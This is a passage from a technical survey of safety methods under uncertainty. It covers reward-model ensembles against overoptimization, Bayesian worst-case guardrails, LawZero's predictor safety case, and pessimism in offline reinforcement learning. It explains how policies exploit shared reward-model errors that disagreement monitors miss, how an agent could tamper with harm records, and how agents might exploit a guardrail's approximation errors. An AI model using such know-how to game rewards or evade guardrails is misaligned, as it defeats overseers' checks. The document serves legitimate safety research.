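An ordinary ensemble of reward models has no explicit prior on rewards and no tested model of its errors, so the Bayesian reply doesn't automatically apply to it. Researchers have instead tried to make selection safer by changing how they combine the members' scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three objectives, each relying on a different link between the members' disagreement and their error.

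| Objective | Score of a response | What it assumes about the members' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the members' scores | Errors largely cancel, so disagreement needs no penalty |
| Minimum, or worst case | Lowest member's score | At least one member doesn't overrate the response |
| Variance penalty | Average minus $\lambda$ times the variance between members | Members disagree more where their average is too high |

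$\lambda$ sets the strength of the variance penalty. One low score can make either conservative objective, the minimum or the variance penalty, reject a response that the mean would select, as in the earlier example with scores of 2, 2 and −1.

An error that all members share still raises the score by its full amount under all three objectives, because it leaves the variance unchanged.

### Two experiments from 2023

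Coste and colleagues tested these objectives in a setting where they could measure the true reward. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label pairs of responses, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. They optimized a language model against the small models and watched for overoptimization, the point at which the 7-billion-parameter model's scores began to fall while the small models' scores kept rising. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

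Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotations and asked whether it matters how the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They then built ensembles of five from these models. Members of a *pretrain ensemble* came from different pretraining runs, while members of a *fine-tune ensemble* shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

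| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | From the 7-billion-parameter reward model, with or without random flips | From people |
| Judge of the result | The model that made the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a separate language model |
| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
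| Size of the reward models | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Largest best-of-N search | 12,500 responses | 64 responses |

In best-of-N selection, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 responses. The mean did overoptimize with flipped labels. All three objectives improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels.

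They also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its reward. With PPO, the conservative objectives alone reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for drifting from the original policy removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final true reward.

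Eisenstein and colleagues found that the 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the two tasks with preference data, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the drift penalty was weak.

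Ensembles with more diverse members did better. On a summarization task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the original policy's 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles, and 90% for pretrain ensembles. The choice of ensemble objective mattered little, though taking the mean score usually worked best or nearly so, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

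Pretrain ensembles still rewarded some undesirable behaviors that all their members scored highly. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The spread of the ensemble's scores was a poor indicator of these problems because the members extrapolated in the same wrong way.

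### Why the results differ

Differences in the labels and the judge are the more likely reasons that Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues. Lack of diversity can't explain it, because Coste and colleagues used only fine-tune ensembles, the less diverse kind, and still reported greater success, even with a far larger best-of-N search.

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the model that labeled the data also defined the true reward. If it favored long answers, the small models trained on its labels would learn to favor them too, but longer answers would count as real improvements. The flipped labels were chosen at random, so they didn't consistently favor any type of response. Human labels can contain a slight systematic preference, such as one for summaries that copy from the source, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimization greatly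 exaggerated this preference.

This could also explain why the two groups ranked the objectives differently. Random label errors can affect each member differently, which makes disagreement a useful warning, so being cautious when members disagree helps. This caution helps little against a systematic preference, which affects all members alike. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results give direct evidence that the judge matters. Their larger reward model, which had learned from the same data as the ensembles, detected less overoptimization than the separate language model did. Training may also have mattered, since they trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped after a fixed 3,000 steps and tracked the rewards throughout.

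### How shared errors hide from disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement can reveal. Suppose each of $J$ models makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is shared by all of them and the $u_j$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

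The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, so adding models reduces the effect of $u$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. The table applies the formulas to five models whose errors each have variance 1. All errors are normally distributed, and a system picks the response with the highest mean score from 100 responses with equal true rewards.

| Share of each model's error variance that is common to all | Average disagreement | Average overestimate of the winner |
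|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 2.40 |

A single model would overestimate the winner by 2.51. As the shared part grows, disagreement falls by a factor of ten while the overestimate more than doubles. An overseer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would therefore place the most trust in the ensemble with the largest overestimate.

The shared error causes this problem only if it varies between responses, because shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

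Afrin and Shihab also prove that we can't identify the shared error from the ensemble's scores alone. If we add some amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. We need an outside measure of quality to separate the two, and that measure has its own errors. When we compare an ensemble with a single stronger judge, we can't distinguish independent noise in the judge from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

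The noise cancels out of the calculation if there are two outside judges whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. Such judges may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families, and the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Penalties based on variance

The 2025 paper *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* keeps the mean score but multiplies the penalty for drifting from the original policy by the variance of the reward estimate. The policy can then move further toward responses with precise scores than toward those with uncertain scores. The paper proves that, under a related constraint, this makes the policy less likely to end up worse than the original. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus normal noise with mean zero and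 known variance, independent across responses. Under this assumption, the variance fully describes the distribution of the error, and the scores cannot share a bias.

In the experiments, the average reward was statistically the same as with ordinary training, but results varied less between training runs. With GPT-2 as the policy, an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model as the judge, the share of runs that ended with a lower score than the original policy fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral-7B with one of the AI judges, the share fell from 36% to 7%.

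The Mistral result is weaker evidence about real reward errors. The AI judge gave a range for each response, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint was treated as the true reward. This setup made the errors unbiased and their variance known. Only the GPT-2 experiment tested whether an ensemble's variance was useful when the ensemble's errors could be biased.

A shared error could make this method less cautious than ordinary training. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the original policy, but every model overrates one of them by 1 point. If the drift penalty has weight 1, the optimal policy makes the overrated response 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the models' scores vary so little that the variance is 0.25 for both responses, the weight falls to 0.25 and the ratio rises to 55. This follows from the training objective,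 although the paper didn't test such a case.

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues gave a formula that includes all three objectives as special cases or approximations. They show that the variance penalty is exactly right if the uncertainty about a reward is normally distributed, but can be too severe otherwise. For ensemble scores of 2, 2 and −1, a penalty with $\lambda=2$ gives −3, lower than any member's score.

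Hahami and colleagues also show that pessimism doesn't follow from Bayesian averaging alone. They derive one version of the formula by treating the trained policy as a posterior over responses. For a reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the drift penalty, that version gives $\mu+s^2/2\beta$, so uncertainty raises the score. They obtain the pessimistic version, $\mu-s^2/2\beta$, by adding an adversary who can change the distribution of rewards but is penalized for doing so. An overseer who wants caution therefore has to choose the pessimistic version, even if the posterior is correct.

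The paper has no experiments. Its formula works only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty, and shared errors violate that assumption. Even without shared errors, five ensemble members give a poor estimate of the variance. If their scores are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard error of 71%.

### The newest tests

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) retested ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, using human preference data and a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It compared the ensembles with a new method that trains several specialized subnetworks, called experts, inside one reward model and then averages the experts' weights. During PPO training, versions of the new method with four or six active experts generally earned higher scores from the judge than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. But the new method's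 scores also declined after peaking.

The method relies on the experts making different errors that averaging can reduce. Merging them leaves only one score, so the overseer can no longer see whether they disagree. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

Afrin and Shihab's audit avoided this problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every combination of five judges selected one. On the 120 test problems, selecting by the five judges' mean score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the minimum score and selecting with a variance penalty each gave 10.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the mean.

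Five judges outperformed the average single judge by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They reduced the overestimate of the winner more clearly. In a separate audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If errors were normal with equal variances, four such judges would reduce the overestimate by about 18%, while four independent judges would halve it.

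The researchers also tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the error after a search. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too wide to be useful, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs to get a useful one. They say their results don't cover frontier-size language models, larger panels of judges or languages other than English. The largest policy in any of the experiments described here was Mistral-7B, so applying their numbers to today's strongest models would be a considerable extrapolation.

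## Setting the caution of a guardrail built on plausible hypotheses

Penalties based on ensemble disagreement fail when all the members make the same mistake. A guardrail can instead keep an explicit list of hypotheses about the world, each with a posterior probability, and judge an action by the most harmful outcome predicted by any hypothesis that remains plausible. A mistake shared by most of the hypotheses then doesn't make the guardrail underestimate the harm, provided the true hypothesis is on the list and remains plausible. The designer has to decide how improbable a hypothesis must become before the guardrail ignores it.

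### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyzed an idealized reinforcement learning agent of this kind. It starts with a countable set of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions and the history so far. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models, adding them in order of posterior probability until their total exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

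Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. Deleting some old files would earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under these models, and leaving the files alone would earn 0.5 under all of them. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps two models and deletes the files, because deleting them earns at least 0.8 under both. With $\beta=0.97$, it keeps all three and leaves the files alone.

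Such an agent avoids trying new things, so it can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its posteriors and calculates the mentor's expected reward under them. The agent defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, but heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

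Their safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*, which can include catastrophes that the designers never thought of. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model. For an event $E$, let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of this model, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

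$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks a different action or defers to the mentor. The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain $\mu_E$, and the mentor can still cause $E$.

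The proof does not depend on $E$ being bad, so an agent cautious enough to avoid releasing a new virus might also leave the first use of a new vaccine to its mentor.

The required caution can also be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 95% guarantee needs $\beta=99.999995\%$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, to raise the truth's posterior probability. However, the ratio of $\mu_E$'s posterior probability to $\mu$'s stays fixed until $E$ happens. If that ratio is 1 to 1,000, a 95% guarantee from the theorem needs $\beta$ of at least 99.995%, however long the mentor demonstrates. And nobody can compute the posterior for a class of models broad enough to plausibly contain the real world.

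### Why the truth stays plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set, but no mentor, to bound the probability of harm. Each hypothesis $i$ has a prior probability $P(i)$ and predicts the next observation and the probability that an action will cause harm. Let $i^*$ be the true hypothesis and $Z_{1:t}$ the first $t$ observations.

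After an observation $z$, Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's posterior by $p^*(z)/m(z)$. Here $p^*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the truth, and $m(z)$ is its average probability under all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. The inverse posterior $W_t=1/P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})$ is therefore multiplied by $m(z)/p^*(z)$. Averaging over observations from the truth gives

$$\mathbb E[W_{t+1}\mid Z_{1:t}]=W_t\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0}p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)}\ \le\ W_t ,$$

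because the probabilities $m(z)$ add up to at most 1. A quantity that never rises on average is called a *supermartingale*.

For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only other hypothesis is that it always lands heads. Both hypotheses start with probability 1/2, so $W_0=2$. After a head, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis is 1/3, so $W_1=3$. After a tail, it is 1, so $W_1=1$. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average of $W_1$ is still 2.

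Ville's inequality limits how far such a quantity can climb: if it is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price multiplied by $1/\delta$ with probability above $\delta$, an investor could expect a profit by waiting for that to happen. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

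$$P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\ \ge\ \delta\,P(i^*)\qquad\text{at every time } t .$$

In the coin example with $\delta=0.05$, this floor is 2.5%. The truth falls below it only if the first six tosses all land heads, which has a probability of 1.6%.

To turn this into a bound on harm, the guardrail goes down the list from the likeliest hypothesis. It keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all likelier ones. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, the truth is in this set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it is, for every possible action $x$,

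$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,i^*)\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{set}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,i).$$

The observations needn't be independent, so an agent can choose its actions based on what it has learned. Once the true hypothesis is in the set, the bound holds for every action simultaneously, including a high-scoring one that a policy found by searching through millions. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, each response had its own error, and coverage fell as the search grew. The bound's advantage depends on having exact posteriors and exact harm predictions.

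### How large the set must be

The floor also shows how much of the posterior a credible set must hold. The following is a deduction from the bound, which Bengio and colleagues state in terms of $\alpha$ instead. If a set leaves out less than $\delta P(i^*)$ of the posterior, it can't leave out the truth while the truth is at or above the floor. For guaranteed 95% coverage at all times, the set must therefore hold more than the following share:

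| Prior probability of the truth | Share of the posterior the set must hold |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 97.5% |
| 1/10 | 99.5% |
| 1/1,024 | 99.995% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 99.999995% |

With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and no data yet, a set of 973 hypotheses holds 95% of the probability. The set's coverage is zero if the truth is one of the other 51 hypotheses, and it is 95% only on average over all 1,024 possible truths. A set that always holds more than 99.995% of the probability must start with all 1,024 hypotheses, but its coverage is honest over the whole class.

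In the worst case, a much smaller share is not enough. Bengio and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. The truth has prior 1/1,024, and a single false hypothesis has the rest. The first observation is a 1 with probability 10% under the truth and with certainty under the false hypothesis. In 10% of runs, the truth's posterior therefore falls below 0.01%, and it stays there because the two hypotheses make identical predictions from then on. A set that stops at 99.99% of the posterior then contains only the false hypothesis, so its coverage is 90%.

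A smaller set is enough when the data keep distinguishing the hypotheses. If the observations are independent draws from the truth and no two hypotheses make the same predictions, the true hypothesis eventually becomes the most likely. For this case, Bengio and colleagues analyze a simpler rule that uses the harm prediction of the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. They prove that, from some point on, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't show when that point comes, and it doesn't cover an agent that learns while it acts, because the agent's observations aren't independent.

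### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each of the 10 arms had 10 known features equal to 0 or 1. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's reward was the number of its counted features equal to 1, plus normal noise with variance 1. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists and tended to choose arms with a high expected reward.

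If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the best arm's mean reward averaged over random episodes, which works out to about 4.1. An arm with that mean explodes half the time, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps.

A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of exploding was above a limit $C$, and the episode ended if it blocked every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes to compare four guardrails at different values of $C$.

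| Harm estimate | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|
| True probability, unavailable in practice | Almost no explosions at low $C$, many at $C=10\%$ |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at low $C$, frequent ones at higher $C$, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| Rule for independent data | Very cautious, much like the worst case with $\alpha$ near 0 |
| Worst case in the plausible set | Few explosions and little reward with $\alpha$ near 0, frequent explosions with $\alpha$ near 1 |

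With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true probability was unsafe at $C=10\%$, because 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion will cause at least one 93% of the time.

The 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 1/20,480, which is a very cautious setting. At the first step, an $\alpha$ this small keeps all 1,024 hypotheses, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that hypothesis, an arm with five features has a mean reward of 5 and explodes 81% of the time. Its actual mean reward is usually 2 or 3, which gives an explosion probability of 2% or 13%. With $C=10\%$, the guardrail would therefore initially allow only arms with at most two features. In about 57% of episodes, no arm would qualify and the episode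 would end before the agent acted.

The researchers also let an agent choose arms at random, without blocking or explosions, and compared the worst-case estimates with the true probabilities. For larger $\alpha$, the estimate exceeded the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this high overall rate came from safer arms. For arms with a true probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

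Some overblocking may be unavoidable even without uncertainty about the world. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a language model can produce any finite text, and no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rules, then a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem doesn't show how often such a guard would block permissible texts in practice.

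### When the assumptions fail

The floor is useful only if the truth's prior probability is above zero, and a prior on a continuous quantity gives every value probability zero. Restricting the class to a countable set of hypotheses avoids this, but the prior on the truth can still be far too small. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Under a uniform prior, the set may leave out only a share of the posterior with about 4.8 million zeros after the decimal point. Many settings compute the same function, which raises the prior probability of each function, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make the bound useful. For continuous classes, the posterior can still concentrate near the truth, but as in the white-noise model, that doesn't guarantee coverage.

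The prior must also give the true hypothesis a positive probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*. Otherwise, even a guardrail that considers every hypothesis can fail. If all of them put an action's risk at 0.1% and the true risk is 50%, the worst case the guardrail finds is still 0.1%. The posterior usually settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which may predict ordinary observations well and rare harms badly. Sometimes it never settles. Bengio and colleagues show that in cases like the earlier one with a fair coin and two biased hypotheses, it swings between the two hypotheses forever.

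The true hypothesis can be missing from the set without harm if a hypothesis that overstates the risk of every dangerous action remains in it. A designer could add pessimistic hypotheses for this reason, but the guardrail would then block more actions.

Cohen and Hutter propose a class of roughly every world-model that a computer program can represent, which is so broad that a missing truth is hardly a concern. The class is countable, but its breadth again makes the prior on the truth small. A common prior for such classes halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the set may leave out only about $5\times10^{-303}$ of the posterior. The designer also has to know a lower bound on the truth's prior to choose $\alpha$. The bandit's uniform prior provided one, but in most applications the bound would be another assumption.

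Approximate posteriors are a particular problem because the guarantee depends on hypotheses with very low probability. Suppose the exact posterior for some quantity is normal with standard deviation 1, and a cautious hypothesis lies 3 units from the center. Its density is about 1% of the peak. If an approximation halves the standard deviation, the density falls to about 15 billionths of the peak, so the guardrail is likely to drop the hypothesis. For neural networks, approximate standard deviations were often ten times too small between clusters of data.

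Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, because the system must also search for a cautious hypothesis each time it checks an action. They suggest training a network to make these estimates quickly, but warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Searching over more actions would then again make the guardrail more likely to miss a harmful one, as with reward models.

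The last problem concerns how the system learns about harm, and more data can't fix it. Two hypotheses might be identical except that one takes "harm" to mean that harm occurred and the other takes it to mean that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative probability stays at its prior value.

If the records miss harmful events, the data favor the wrong meaning of harm. A hypothesis under which records should match real harm might give a harmful event a 1% probability of going unrecorded, while the hypothesis about records gives it 99%. Each unrecorded event then shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the hypothesis about records, and three shift them by a factor of nearly a million. A guardrail that averages over the hypotheses would come to treat unrecorded harm as harmless.

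If $\alpha$ is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both hypotheses until the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This protection ends after a failure, because the floor applies only to the hypothesis that generates the observations.

### LawZero's safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's safety case of July 2026, also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the predictor's hypotheses include at least one correct causal model of the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is plausible because natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model.

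The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from *communication acts*, which record only that someone made a claim. A web page stating that the Earth is flat is therefore evidence that someone made that claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training pushes the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. For harder questions, another component proposes relevant intermediate statements, and the system averages over whether they are true.

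The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a threshold or more. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, where the log-odds rise by 0.70, but release one that raises it from 30% to 40%, where the rise is 0.44. A developer who wanted to limit the increase in percentage points would need an additional rule.

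Small increases can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds by 0.05, the probability of harm would go from 1% to 60%. The safety case therefore sets a separate limit for the whole deployment. It assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within that limit, and requires developers to check or assume this for each use.

Unlike the worst-case guardrail, this one averages over hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior predicts certain catastrophe, while the others put the risk at 0.1%. The average is 1.1%, but the worst plausible case is 100%. An exact average still gives some protection, because it includes the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the floor implies that

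$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,i^*)\ \le\ \frac{\text{average probability of harm}}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

If the true hypothesis has prior probability 1/1,024 and $\delta=0.05$, the guardrail would have to block every action with an average risk above about 0.0005% to guarantee a true risk of at most 10%.

The safety case uses the word "coverage" for two other requirements. *Semantic coverage* means that the predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question unless the data do. If "harm to users" might include emotional dependence, the predictor must give that reading some probability, so that it can raise the harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor with enough data and computation will have this property. They argue that language models already understand language well, and that a wrong meaning would conflict with paraphrases, translations and measurements.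 They propose testing this on pairs of statements that differ only slightly. *Safety-query coverage* means that questions about harm make up at least a certain share of training. Neither property guarantees that a harm estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and let $K$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most $KR$. If $R$ were one in a billion and $K$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million, but nobody can compute either number directly.

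Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because severe harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns of conversation for each. If the guardrail had to misjudge all 10,000 turns, and each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of harm would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. This number is only an illustration, since their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, a single false belief, such as the belief that encouraging isolation is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. They reply that such a belief should be rare because it would conflict with other evidence, and training penalizes such conflicts. Researchers could disprove this claim by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

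Even if $K$ and $R$ were both small, the theorem wouldn't guarantee coverage of the true risk, because it defines "dangerous" by the posterior's harm probabilities. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.1% when the true probability is 50%, a predictor that reproduces the 0.1% exactly counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the dataset contains enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

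The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computation, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. LawZero nevertheless says in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of training, where a predictor closer to the posterior makes fewer dangerous errors, but it doesn't apply to the guardrail's threshold. In the exploding bandit, the most cautious settings blocked almost every action even though the posteriors were exact.

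## Setting the lower bound in offline reinforcement learning

The worst-case guardrail evaluated actions that a separate agent had proposed. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the caution is usually built into the policy itself. The policy learns from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results and can't try new actions during training, so most methods penalize actions with little data, often by ranking actions by a lower bound on their value.

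### Why untested actions look too good

Many methods learn a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves each estimate toward the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that never occur in the data. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, an untested action can win simply because the network's random starting weights gave it a high value. An agent that could act would try the action and discover the mistake. Offline, the error remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier states. If every target is 0.1 too high and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors add up to $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$.

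Rarely tested actions cause a similar problem. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each reward has noise with standard deviation 1. If the dataset contains 100 trials of each of nine actions but only one trial of the tenth, the tenth has the highest average reward in 44% of datasets. In those datasets, its average is too high by a mean of about 0.9. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the error and which action is chosen.

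### The pessimism theorem

Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the last of $H$ steps. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest result. Let $\hat V_{h+1}$ be the estimated value of the next state. Let $\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}$ be the true expected reward plus the true average of $\hat V_{h+1}$, and let $\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$ be the estimate of this sum from the data. The theorem assumes that

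$$P\Big(\big|\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,h\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\xi .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the learned policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

which is twice the penalty summed along the best policy's path.

With a single step, the proof takes one line. Write $\mu(a)$ for an action's true value, $\hat\mu(a)$ for its estimate, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the chosen one:

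$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The outer inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than its penalty. The middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalized estimate.

Only the best action's penalty appears in the result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that the guarantee depends only on how much the method underestimates the optimal policy. If the people or policy that collected the data took the best action in just 1% of 10,000 cases, the data still contain 100 examples of it, and the learned policy can do better than they did.

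The first inequality, however, requires a valid bound for $\hat a$, and nobody knows in advance which action that will be. The penalty must therefore bound the errors of all actions at once. The theorem assumes this coverage condition and doesn't show that any particular posterior or ensemble satisfies it. (This literature also uses "coverage" for whether a dataset contains enough examples of an action.) As in best-of-N selection, the margins must be wider when there are more options.

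Jin and colleagues do prove the premise for problems in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. There the penalty is $\beta$ times the posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian linear regression, with

$$\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$$

for $K$ recorded episodes and an unspecified constant $c$. With 10 features, 20 steps, 1,000 episodes and $\xi=0.05$, $\beta$ is about $800c$, whereas a 95% credible interval uses 1.96. Part of the difference arises because the regression assumes noise with variance 1, although the total reward can be as high as 20. The multiplier must also allow for every state and action, and for values that come from the same data as the regression. The proof therefore doesn't support a penalty of two posterior standard deviations, even in a linear problem.

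### A choice between two actions

Suppose each reward has noise with standard deviation 0.5. The dataset contains 100 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and two trials of action B, with an average of 0.9. Each action's one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.64 standard errors below its average.

| | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.35 | |
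| 95% lower bound | 0.52 | 0.32 | A |
| Lower bound if an ensemble understates B's uncertainty threefold | 0.52 | 0.71 | B |

The faulty bound for B has 71% coverage instead of 95%. A much smaller error, understating B's uncertainty by a factor of just over 1.5, would have been enough to change the choice.

If the true values are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, choosing by the average picks B in 20% of datasets. Using the correct bounds reduces this to about 1%, but using the faulty ones reduces it only to 12%. Multiplying both penalties by 2.7 would restore the choice of A in the table, but to set that multiplier, a designer would have to know how much the ensemble had understated B's uncertainty. The larger multiplier would also penalize A more than necessary.

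Correct bounds can also lead to worse choices. If B's true value is 0.9, choosing A loses 0.3 on every use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even though the true values there might be high.

### Penalties on unfamiliar actions

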